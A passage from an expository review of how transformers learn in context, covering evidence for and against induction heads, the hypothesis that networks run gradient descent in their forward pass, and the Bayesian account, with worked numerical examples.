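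In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why the switch is so abrupt. They trained two-layer transformers on prompts that showed two handwritten characters with random labels, then repeated one of the characters as a query. For a long time the network guessed between the two labels in the prompt, with accuracy near 50%. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99%. The circuit has to write each item's predecessor into that item's vector, match the query to the right predecessor, and copy the label to the output. When the researchers supplied everything except the copying from the start of training, the network learned to copy smoothly, with no plateau. Supplying everything except the matching had a similar effect.

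They explain this with a simple model, which is easiest to follow with single numbers. Let a, b and c measure how well the network does each of the three jobs, and suppose that the output is their product and should be 1. Training to reduce the squared error then changes a at a rate proportional to

$$(1 - abc)\,bc$$

If all three start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. By the time they reach 0.5, it is about 0.22, more than 20 times faster, because each part is nearly useless until the others work. If b and c are already 1, the rate is 1 − a, which starts high and falls smoothly. By this reasoning, any circuit whose parts depend on each other could form abruptly, so an abrupt improvement isn't specific evidence of induction heads.

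Singh and colleagues also show that ablation, which means disabling a component to see which behavior depends on it, can mislead when components are redundant. Many of the eight heads in their model's second layer became induction heads. Accuracy was about 98% both when the strongest head was disabled and when it was the only one kept, so either the strongest head or the other seven were enough. The first test alone would suggest that the strongest head hardly mattered, and the second alone would suggest that it was responsible for nearly all of the model's accuracy.

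### The case for language models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 language models, the largest with 13 billion weights. They needed a measure of in-context learning that didn't depend on a choice of tasks, so they compared how well a model predicts early and late in a text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The loss L on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a lower loss is better. Their measure, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, is

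$$L_{50} - L_{500}$$

the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th. This is in-context learning in the broad sense.

In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short period early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed about the same. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. The researchers then altered the attention heads so that each item's key could include the previous item's key, which lets one layer do what otherwise takes two. With this change, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier.

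The ablations are better evidence. In small models made only of attention layers, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning by this measure. Ordinary transformers also have feedforward layers, which process each position separately, and these make the effect of disabling a head harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models. They graded their own evidence as follows:

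| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feedforward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the work | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of the work | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also pointed out a confound: the sudden improvement might mark the point at which a model learns to combine heads across layers, which would make several mechanisms possible at once. Singh and colleagues' explanation of the abruptness makes this worry more serious. In the recent review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the ablations cited as causal support for the account still come only from the attention-only model.

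Olsson and colleagues reported that some induction heads in their 13-billion-weight model also match by meaning, which partly answers the concern that copying is too crude to explain much of what large models do. One head attended to the corresponding words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the label depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These examples make it plausible that such heads could handle new tasks, but they are too few to show how much of what large models do depends on them.

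### Testing the claim on tasks

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) tested the claim on larger models by measuring few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after a few example pairs. One task was to label a sequence of letters "Foo" if it repeated a pair, like X H X H, and "Bar" if it didn't. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B got 91.3% right. Disabling the 1% of heads that scored highest for induction cut its accuracy to 59.7%, not far above chance. Disabling random heads in the same layers cut it only to 85.9%.

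Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that such experiments are less decisive than they look because they disable two kinds of head at once. One kind carries a task vector (Yin and Steinhardt call it a function vector), an internal summary of the examples that later layers use to determine which task to perform. To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct answers, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer.

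They did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In seven of them, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. But in most models, the top heads on one score were typically around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. Disabling a model's induction heads is therefore likely to disable some of its task-vector heads too.

Yin and Steinhardt then disabled each kind of head while sparing the top 2% of the other kind, and tested the models on 19 language tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling task-vector heads still reduced accuracy considerably, and the gap grew with model size. The two kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model, which casts doubt on Olsson and colleagues' extrapolation from small models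 to large ones.

Redundancy is less of a worry here than in Singh and colleagues' network, because Yin and Steinhardt disabled up to 20% of a model's heads at once. However, the task-vector heads they left intact often had fairly high induction scores. The experiment shows that large models can do without their specialized induction heads, but the remaining heads may still do some matching and copying.

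One of Crosbie and Shutova's results is harder to explain by overlap. Instead of disabling the heads, they blocked only their attention to items that had followed similar items. Accuracy on the letter task still fell from 91.3% to 65.3%. A task-vector head might gather its information from the same places, so the result isn't conclusive. The two studies also used different tasks. In the letter task, "Foo" and "Bar" are both in the prompt, so a model can answer by copying the label of a similar example. In many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, the model has to supply the answer itself. Induction heads could well be important for the first kind of task but not the second.

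### Why two measures credit different heads

Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations with Olsson and colleagues' measure, which they call the token-loss difference, and got the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million weights, disabling induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than disabling task-vector heads did, although the gap shrank in larger models.

Most of this is because names and phrases recur in ordinary text, so copying helps a model more and more as a text goes on. Olsson and colleagues illustrate this with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. After the sudden change in training, their models were better at completing "The Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Few-shot prompts often require an answer that isn't there to copy. Given "Greece: Athens,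 China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model has to answer "Cairo".

The token-loss difference also measures how much predictions improve within a text, not how good they are. A model with losses of 4.0 and 3.6 scores 0.4, while a model with losses of 3.0 and 2.7 scores 0.3, although it predicts better at both points. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. A looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers twice, gained more from context than a standard one but still had a higher loss, even at the end of the text.

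Kapl and colleagues also trained a model that started with four layers and grew to 36 by duplicating them. The comparison was based on a 3-billion-weight design, and all three models read the same text in the same order. In each model, disabling task-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while disabling induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. But on both measures, the grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the standard model did. So even transformers with the same training data can differ in how much they rely on each kind of head.

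### Training a model not to copy

Ablation shows what a trained model uses, but induction heads might still be needed earlier, while the model is learning. Yin and Steinhardt tracked seven models during training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and task-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many task-vector heads had started as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps models develop the more complex task-vector mechanism.

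Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this kind of idea by changing how a model is trained. They trained one model with a billion weights in the normal way. In training the other, they ignored errors on any token it could have predicted by copying, because the same pair of tokens had occurred earlier in the text. This removed 31.7% of the training signal. After 5,000 steps, the normal model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens ignored at random, reached 93.5%, so the reduced training signal didn't explain the altered model's poor copying.

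The altered model still did about as well as the normal model on 34 few-shot tasks that need a new answer, getting 19.5% right against 20.6%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. When the researchers removed examples that shared the query's answer, the altered model got 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%, so part of the normal model's score had apparently come from copying. On tasks where the answer is in the prompt, the altered model did worse in nearly all cases where the two models clearly differed.

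The token-loss difference was misleading here. It jumped in the normal model and got worse over training in the altered one, as if the altered model were losing the ability to learn in context. On tokens that neither model could have copied, the jump disappeared and the two models were about equal.

These results make it less likely that few-shot learning depends on the sudden formation of induction heads. They don't quite refute the stepping-stone conjecture, since one of the altered model's 128 heads still scored above 80% for matching, compared with 12 in the normal model. The accuracies are also low, and the main comparison rests on one training run for each model, though a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

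### What induction heads explain

*Making sense of transformer success* (2025), a philosophical article on explanations of language models, argues that induction heads provide a mechanistic explanation of in-context learning. It uses a standard account from the philosophy of science, which defines a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organized so that they regularly produce some phenomenon. The two-layer circuit fits this definition very well. Researchers know its parts and what each of them does, and they have shown what happens in small models without them. But the circuit produces only the repetition of what followed an earlier occurrence of the same item. To connect it to in-context learning, the article relies on Olsson and colleagues' evidence from training and from altered attention heads. That evidence concerns the token-loss difference, so it supports a claim about only part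 of in-context learning in the broad sense.

Even copying involves more than induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in eight small language models, disabling the feedforward layer next to the strongest induction head hurt copying about as much as disabling the head itself, or more. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when the right continuation depends on a hidden context, induction heads rely on other heads that help determine which context applies.

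A single answer can also draw on more than one mechanism. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on several labeled number sequences that followed different rules and repeatedly interrupted one another. When a label signaled that an earlier sequence was about to resume, the network needed the label to predict the first item, but to predict the second it relied mostly on the item before it. Separate circuits handled the two predictions, and the ability to predict the second item developed much earlier in training. The researchers found a similar gap between the first and second tokens of a language model's answers in a translation task.

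A defender of induction heads could say that the definition is too narrow. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second type of induction head that copies whole words by meaning rather than token by token, and is responsible for tasks such as translating a word. The two types work independently. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. The researchers think the heads that copy meanings may matter more for in-context learning in general.

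Extending the term "induction head" to anything that matches and copies would be the kind of broadening that McGrath and Russin warn about. Floyd and colleagues' chemical mixture would then qualify, because it returns the label of the example that most resembles the query. Still, "system that matches and copies" may be a reasonable kind. Anything that predicts this way, whatever it is made of, should tend to make the "Mrs Potter" mistake when a familiar item has a new continuation, much as animals with lateral inhibition should see Mach bands. But this kind would be narrower than "in-context learner". Even within transformers, Gibson and colleagues found that the statistical induction head is one of several circuits that the same small network can form.

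Matching and copying also can't explain how a network answers 6 to the prompt (1, 2), (2, 4), 3, because the prompt contains no 6 to copy. A network that gives this answer has to work out a rule from the pairs, as Garg and colleagues' transformers did.

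## Gradient descent carried out inside the network's forward pass

A network that answers 6 has to do some arithmetic on the pairs. According to a popular hypothesis, this arithmetic is gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, applied to a much smaller model. In the forward pass, a network turns an input into an output by computing new vectors at every layer. These vectors could represent a small temporary model, such as the w in y = wx, that improves from layer to layer.

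This hypothesis could mean that some set of weights would make a transformer run gradient descent, that training finds such weights in small networks, or that large language models work this way. A proof can establish the first, but the other two require experiments, and most of the good ones have used small networks.

### One gradient step as an attention sum

Gradient descent starts with a guess for w and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error. If the error is half the sum of the squared differences between w xᵢ and yᵢ, a step with learning rate η is

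$$w' = w - \eta \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

For the numerical prompt (1, 2), (2, 4), 3, with a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient summed over the two examples is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. One step therefore changes the weight to 1.0, and the prediction for 3 is 3.0, half the 6.0 that least squares gives.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, show that a single attention head can produce the same 3.0. They use linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns scores into shares, so the output is simply each value times its score, added up. Suppose the key of each pair is its input, the value is its output times the learning rate, and the query vector is the new input. Then the head computes

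$$\sum_i (\eta\, y_i)(x_i\, x_{\text{query}}) = \Big(\eta \sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\, x_{\text{query}}$$

The part in brackets is exactly the weight that one gradient step from zero would give. In the example, the scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and 0.1 × 30 is 3.0. The head never needs to compute w itself. Its output can also fall outside the range between 2 and 4, unlike that of ordinary attention to the outputs, because its scores don't have to add up to 1. Garg and colleagues had used almost the same formula, with an average in place of the sum, as one of the simple baselines for their transformer.

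Additional layers can carry out more steps of gradient descent. In the construction, the head also subtracts the new weight's prediction from each example's output, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) become (1, 1) and (2, 2). A second layer that processes these new pairs in the same way adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 0.5 to the implied weight, which makes the prediction 4.5. After five layers it would be about 5.8. The network changes the data, whereas ordinary gradient descent changes the weight, but the predictions are the same.

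The construction needs each input and its output to be in one vector, but an ordinary prompt presents them as separate items. When von Oswald and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on separate items, the first layer learned to combine each item with its neighbor, much as a previous-token head does. The whole network then matched one gradient step rather than two, because the first layer was used for copying. The researchers used ordinary attention in that layer because they couldn't train the network with linear attention alone.

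### What training finds in small networks

von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random linear functions of ten numbers, with ten examples in each prompt. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best learning rate, even when they made the inputs larger than any in training. They also compared the weights. After a correction for scale, the learned weights looked the same as the constructed ones, and a network halfway between the two worked equally well. The match depended on the variety of the training data. It failed for networks trained on a very small fixed set of tasks and was almost perfect with more than 2,048.

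The match also has a mathematical explanation. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that, on average over such prompts, a single linear layer can do no better than one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix, so the step can be larger in some directions than others. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the best layer takes a plain gradient step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) contains a similar proof, and according to Ahn and colleagues, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that training reaches this optimum.

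The single layer that does best on average can still be far off on a particular prompt. For prompts with two pairs, where the inputs and the coefficient come from a standard bell curve, Ahn and colleagues' formula gives a learning rate that corresponds to 0.25 here. That layer would answer 7.5 to the numerical prompt. A rate of 0.2 would give exactly 6, but only because the squares of these two inputs add up to 5, and the layer has to use the same rate for every prompt.

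Ahn and colleagues also trained three-layer linear transformers on functions of five numbers, with 20 examples per prompt. The inputs varied much less in some directions than in others. The networks learned to take larger steps in the directions with little variation, and did not get closer to plain gradient descent as training went on. This is weaker evidence than the single-layer result, because the researchers had fixed many weights at zero before training. Their proof for deeper networks shows only that training could settle at such solutions, and there may be others.

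Ordinary softmax attention fits the account less well. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, a single head could not match a gradient step. Two heads did much better because, as their learned weights showed, the second roughly canceled the part of the first head's output that the exponentials had distorted. Adding layer normalization, another standard component, also made the match worse.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) studied ordinary transformers of various sizes on linear functions of eight numbers. They compared a 16-layer network's predictions with those of several textbook methods, including nearest neighbors, one gradient step and least squares. Least squares was by far the closest, with an average squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. With fewer than eight examples, many functions fit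 the data perfectly, but the network still agreed with least squares, which picks the function with the smallest coefficients.

Among shallower networks, those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks the coefficients toward zero. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was poor. So transformers trained on the same task can end up with different algorithms just because they have different numbers of layers.

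Agreement with least squares is weak evidence of how a network gets its answer, because least squares is the correct solution to this task and any good method will approach it. Akyürek and colleagues therefore looked for intermediate results. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to read quantities from the internal vectors of a transformer that had learned functions of four numbers. The probe could recover the sum of each input times its output by about layer 7, and the least-squares coefficients by about layer 12. In the numerical prompt, these quantities are 10 and 2. The probe results make it more plausible that the network fits an explicit linear model. But gradient descent and direct division of 10 by 5 both use the sum, so finding it doesn't show which method the network uses. A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use.

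### Faster than gradient descent

Transformers with several layers did better than the hypothesis predicts. Von Oswald and colleagues found that two-layer and five-layer linear transformers beat two and five steps of plain gradient descent, respectively. The transformers closely matched GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step so that they vary more evenly, which makes the next step more effective.

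Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that ordinary transformers learn something closer to Newton's method. A second-order method like Newton's uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. In the numerical prompt, the curvature is the sum of the squared inputs, S = 5, and least squares needs its inverse, 1/5. The iterative version of Newton's method finds the inverse without dividing, by improving an estimate M:

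$$M' = 2M - M S M$$

The prediction is M × 10 × 3. If M starts at 0.1, the first prediction is 3.0, the same as after one gradient step. The two methods then continue as follows:

| Further updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| Newton's method | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.625 | 5.977 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step. Newton's method squares the fraction that remains, so it goes from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256 in three steps. Gradient descent would need seven steps to go from 1/2 to 1/256, and the gap grows exponentially.

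Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on Garg and colleagues' task of learning linear functions of 20 numbers from up to 40 examples. To get a prediction from every layer, they trained a separate output layer for each one. From about layer 3 to layer 9, each layer improved the prediction as much as roughly three Newton iterations would. Some layers improved it as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps would.

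They then made the task harder for gradient descent by giving half the input directions 100 times the variance of the others. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge, because a learning rate small enough for the high-variance directions is far too small for the rest. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the easier inputs. A 12-layer network that took one gradient step per layer could not perform this well.

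These experiments rule out plain gradient descent for this network, but they don't establish that it uses Newton's method. Fu and colleagues claim only that it approximates some second-order method, and BFGS, another method of that kind, showed a similar pattern. They also prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton iterations. But the trained network must work differently from their construction, which performs one iteration per layer, because it progressed about three times as fast.

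Whether to call the network's method gradient descent is partly a matter of terminology, because in this literature the term can mean anything from one plain step to methods that are exponentially faster. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) proves that each layer of a linear transformer can be interpreted as a variant of preconditioned gradient descent. According to Fu and colleagues, that work also found that a variant of gradient descent can implicitly approximate a matrix inverse and become as fast as a second-order method. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that weights also exist that let a transformer carry out second-order methods for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

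Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, in the same way. It also learned in context, but with much larger errors, and its predictions fit recent examples better than earlier ones, as one would expect from gradient descent that updates after every example. The researchers suggest that the LSTM's limited memory forces it to learn this way. Here a difference in mechanism leads to a difference in behavior, as Kim would expect. Someone who had studied only the transformer would have no reason to predict that the order of the examples would affect the LSTM so much.

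### Whether language models do it

None of these networks learned from ordinary text. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argue that language models perform "implicit finetuning", as if the examples in the prompt had briefly trained them further. Their argument starts from similar algebra. Without the step that turns scores into shares, attention to a prompt splits into a part that doesn't depend on the examples and a part that does:

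$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,q, \qquad \Delta W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Here W₀ gives the output without examples, and the sum runs over the items in the examples. A gradient step on a layer of weights also adds a sum of products, each of an error and an input. But ΔW is a gradient step only if the values vᵢ are the errors of some model, which the algebra doesn't guarantee. In their construction, von Oswald and colleagues choose the weights so that the values are errors.

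Dai and colleagues therefore also compared the two processes in experiments. They gave GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights up to 32 examples of each of six text classification tasks. They also finetuned the weights that produce keys and values on the same examples, in the same order, with one step per example. On average, in-context learning correctly classified 86% of the cases that finetuning had corrected in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. The two processes also changed the output of the attention layers in somewhat similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, compared with about 0 for random changes, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

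The accuracy scores make these similarities less impressive. On SST2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, the smaller model got 70.5% right without examples, 73.9% after finetuning and 92.7% with examples in its prompt. If in-context learning were equivalent to this finetuning, it should not do so much better. In-context learning also got 91.8% of the cases that finetuning corrected, but any process with 92.7% accuracy overall will get most of them right. On SST5, a harder task with five possible labels, the overlap was 66.7% although in-context accuracy was only 45.0%, so accuracy may not explain all of it. But both processes may have succeeded on the easier cases. A shared direction is also unsurprising if both make the model more likely to answer with the task's labels.

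Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that researchers have treated results about what a transformer could do as evidence about what language models actually do. They make several arguments, which aren't equally strong:

- Like Garg and colleagues' networks, the small transformers in this research train on the prompt format that they are tested on. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that language models work differently.
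- At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would need more than 99.99% of the weights for keys and queries to be zero. The real weights are nowhere near this. However, a network could do the same computation with its vectors written in different coordinates, and then far fewer of the weights would be zero.
- The construction divides by the number of examples, so its weights would have to change whenever that number did. A language model can handle prompts of different lengths with the same weights. This is a problem for that construction, though not necessarily for every way of implementing gradient descent.
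- Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, since it adds up their contributions, but the order of the examples affects a language model's answers.

The argument from order is the most convincing. If two algorithms are equivalent, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. This rules out gradient descent on the whole batch, which ignores order. It doesn't immediately rule out Dai and colleagues' version, which takes one example at a time and so can depend on order. To be equivalent, that version would have to depend on order in the same way as the language model does.

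In experiments with LLaMA-7B and other models, Shen and colleagues found that in-context learning and gradient descent changed the probabilities of possible answers differently. How the two compared also varied with the model, the dataset and the number of examples. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. That seems generous to the claim that the prompt does what finetuning on its examples would do. A language model might still run something like gradient descent on a small internal model in some of its layers, but testing this idea would require specifying that internal model, its starting point and the error it reduces. Even von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

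### Mechanism or redescription

A more recent result applies to attention in general and doesn't require the linear kind. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that when attention feeds into a feedforward layer, the effect of the context is always the same as that of a small change to the feedforward weights. The derivation is short. Let a be the output of attention without the context, and a + δ its output with the context. The feedforward layer first multiplies its input by a matrix W, and

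$$W(a + \delta) = (W + \Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{a \cdot a}$$

Suppose, for example, that W and a are single numbers, W is 5, and the context raises a from 1 to 1.2. The layer computes 5 × 1.2 = 6, the same result it would give without the context if W were 6. The paper describes this change in weights as "never performed on the hardware". Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to every position in the input, to later layers and to blocks with layer normalization. They checked it on simple linear regression and describe tests on large models as possible future work.

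The equation is correct, but it doesn't explain how a network learns from examples. It holds for any context that affects the output of attention, including example pairs with shuffled outputs, an unrelated paragraph, or even a context that makes the answers worse. All of these would count as implicit weight updates. ΔW also depends on a, which depends on the query, so each new query generally needs a different update. By contrast, the gradient step in the numerical prompt gives one weight, 1.0, for all queries, so it predicts 3.0 for 3 and 5.0 for 5.

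*Learning without training* also derives a form of gradient descent from how these updates change as the network reads more of the prompt. This would be informative if the updates all reduced a single error specified in advance. But any sequence of weight changes counts as gradient descent if a different error can be chosen at each step.

"Implicit weight update" in this sense is another way of saying that the output depends on the context. The description may still be useful, for instance for comparing the effects of different prompts, but it applies whether or not the network learns anything. The claim about a single layer of linear attention, however, could have been false, because training might have produced other weights or the predictions might have stopped matching on larger inputs. The corresponding claim about deeper transformers was tested in the same way and failed for plain gradient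 descent.

Some descriptions are so broad that no such test could count against them. Behrouz and colleagues treat both network designs and their training methods as nested optimization problems. A description that fits every trained network can't help identify in-context learners or explain what they have in common. Vladymyrov and colleagues' proof raises a similar concern, since it covers every layer of a linear transformer, but they also investigate which variant of gradient descent the networks learn. When the amount of noise differed between prompts, the networks learned a method that carries over part of each step to the next and adjusts to the noise level. This finding is specific, and training could have produced a different method.

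In *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, Zhang and Xing (2026) describe implicit gradient descent as still "the dominant theoretical narrative" about in-context learning, and try to derive a testable consequence from it. On their reading, a transformer that runs gradient descent treats the random errors in its examples as independent. They prove that if successive errors are strongly related, a predictor that accounts for this does better than any that ignores it, and that a simplified state-space model can learn to be such a predictor. But the proof compares the state-space model with a formula that stands in for transformers, and a trained transformer need not follow that formula. They also acknowledge that state-space models can implement gradient descent, so a network's architecture doesn't determine which method it uses.

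Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that an induction head may be a special case of learning by gradient descent. The sequence A B A C A B A shows how this could work. Each letter is a vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else, and each input letter has the next letter as its output. The dot product of two inputs is 1 if the letters match and 0 otherwise, so the attention sum for the final A adds up B, C and B, the letters that followed the earlier As. With a learning rate of 1/3, one gradient step from zero gives B a probability of 2/3 and C a probability of 1/3, as a statistical induction head does.

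The match is incomplete because B has occurred only twice before another letter and would need a rate of 1/2. Ordinary attention makes this adjustment automatically when it turns scores into shares. The two mechanisms still do nearly the same arithmetic in this example, so they are clearly more alike than jadeite and nephrite are.

The same algebra connects attention with recurrence. A recurrent network that kept only the running total of 10 could multiply it by 3 when the query arrived, getting 30 as linear attention does. With a learning rate of 0.1, both would output 3.0. By Polger and Shapiro's conditions, the two may well be the same realizer in different architectures.

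If a linear transformer and a recurrent network both learn in context by one step of gradient descent, findings about one should carry over to the other. For example, a one-step learner whose fixed learning rate gives half the right answer when the example inputs are 1 and 2 will give twice the right answer when they are 2 and 4, because the sum of the squared inputs rises from 5 to 20. Anyone who found this error in the linear transformer would have good reason to expect it in the recurrent network, but no reason to expect it in Akyürek and colleagues' 16-layer transformer, which closely matches least squares.

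## Bayesian inference over possible tasks

Least squares answers 6 to the prompt (1, 2), (2, 4), 3 because a slope of 2 fits both pairs exactly. If the outputs contain random errors, though, other slopes could have produced the same pairs, and the best answer also depends on how common each slope was in training. According to the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a trained network predicts as if it considered every task it might be facing, weighted each by its probability given the examples, and averaged the predictions. For examples D, a query x and an output y, the formula is

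$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_t P(y \mid x, t)\,P(t \mid D), \qquad P(t \mid D) \propto P(D \mid t)\,P(t)$$

The prior P(t) is how probable task t is before any examples arrive. The likelihood P(D | t) is how probable the examples are if t is the task. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior P(t | D), and averaging the tasks' predictions with these weights gives the posterior predictive. (With infinitely many tasks, the sum becomes an integral.)

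A coin of unknown bias is the simplest case. If every bias is equally likely at first, the posterior predictive probability of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so one head on the first flip raises it from 1/2 to 2/3. Edelman and colleagues' formula for the next letter in a Markov chain is the same calculation with more than two outcomes.

### Why training favors the posterior predictive

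Suppose that each training sequence comes from a task drawn at random from the prior. Let p(y | c) be the true probability that y comes next after the context c. By the rules of probability, this is the posterior predictive. If the network gives y a probability of q(y | c), its expected log loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[-\sum_y p(y \mid c)\log p(y \mid c)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\sum_y p(y \mid c)\log\frac{p(y \mid c)}{q(y \mid c)}\Big]$$

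The first term measures how unpredictable the data are, and no network can reduce it. The second is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q, which is never negative and is zero only when the network's predictions equal the posterior predictive. After one flip that lands heads, a network's expected loss is 0.637 if it gives heads a probability of 2/3, 0.693 if it gives 1/2, and 0.838 if it gives 0.9.

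In *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) write the excess loss in classification tasks in this way. They prove that, under suitable conditions, both transformers and plain feedforward networks reduce it at close to the best possible rate. A similar result holds for squared error. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) split a network's error into two parts. The first is the "Bayes gap", the network's distance from the best predictor, which better training can shrink. The second is the uncertainty about the task that remains after the examples, which only more examples can reduce.

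The argument doesn't depend on attention or layers, so it applies to any network that is flexible enough. But it identifies only the best possible predictions, which a network may be too small to make or may not reach in training. It also doesn't determine what a network will do with contexts that never occur in training, because predictions there don't affect the loss. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), Wakayama and Suzuki's analysis implies that even a smaller change, drawing the inputs from a different distribution than in training, can increase the Bayes gap.

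### Hidden concepts in text

Few-shot prompts are unlike most of the text a language model is trained on. Documents rarely list unrelated people with their nationalities, yet GPT-3 gives "Polish" as the most likely continuation of "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was". In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) explain how training on ordinary documents could produce this ability.

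In their model of text, every document has a hidden concept, such as "biography", that determines which words tend to follow which. In a biography, a name usually leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. Formally, each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a chain of hidden states in which each state depends only on the one before it and produces one visible token. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states. A network that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the preceding tokens, and it could do the same with a prompt.

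The difficulty is that a prompt makes a very odd document, since a biography seldom goes from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the network can still find the right concept θ* if each example contains enough evidence to outweigh these jumps. For every other concept θ, they require

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

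where k is the number of tokens in an example. Each term on the left measures how well the j-th token distinguishes θ* from θ, and the terms on the right limit the damage done by the start of each example and the separator before it. When the condition holds, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, since only the left side grows with k.

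The proof depends on strong assumptions. The network has to match the training distribution exactly. The separator has to come from special hidden states and can't be much more typical of one concept than another. Each example has to begin roughly as text after a separator would in training, and no relevant step can have zero probability. The prompt's concept has to be among those in the training data.

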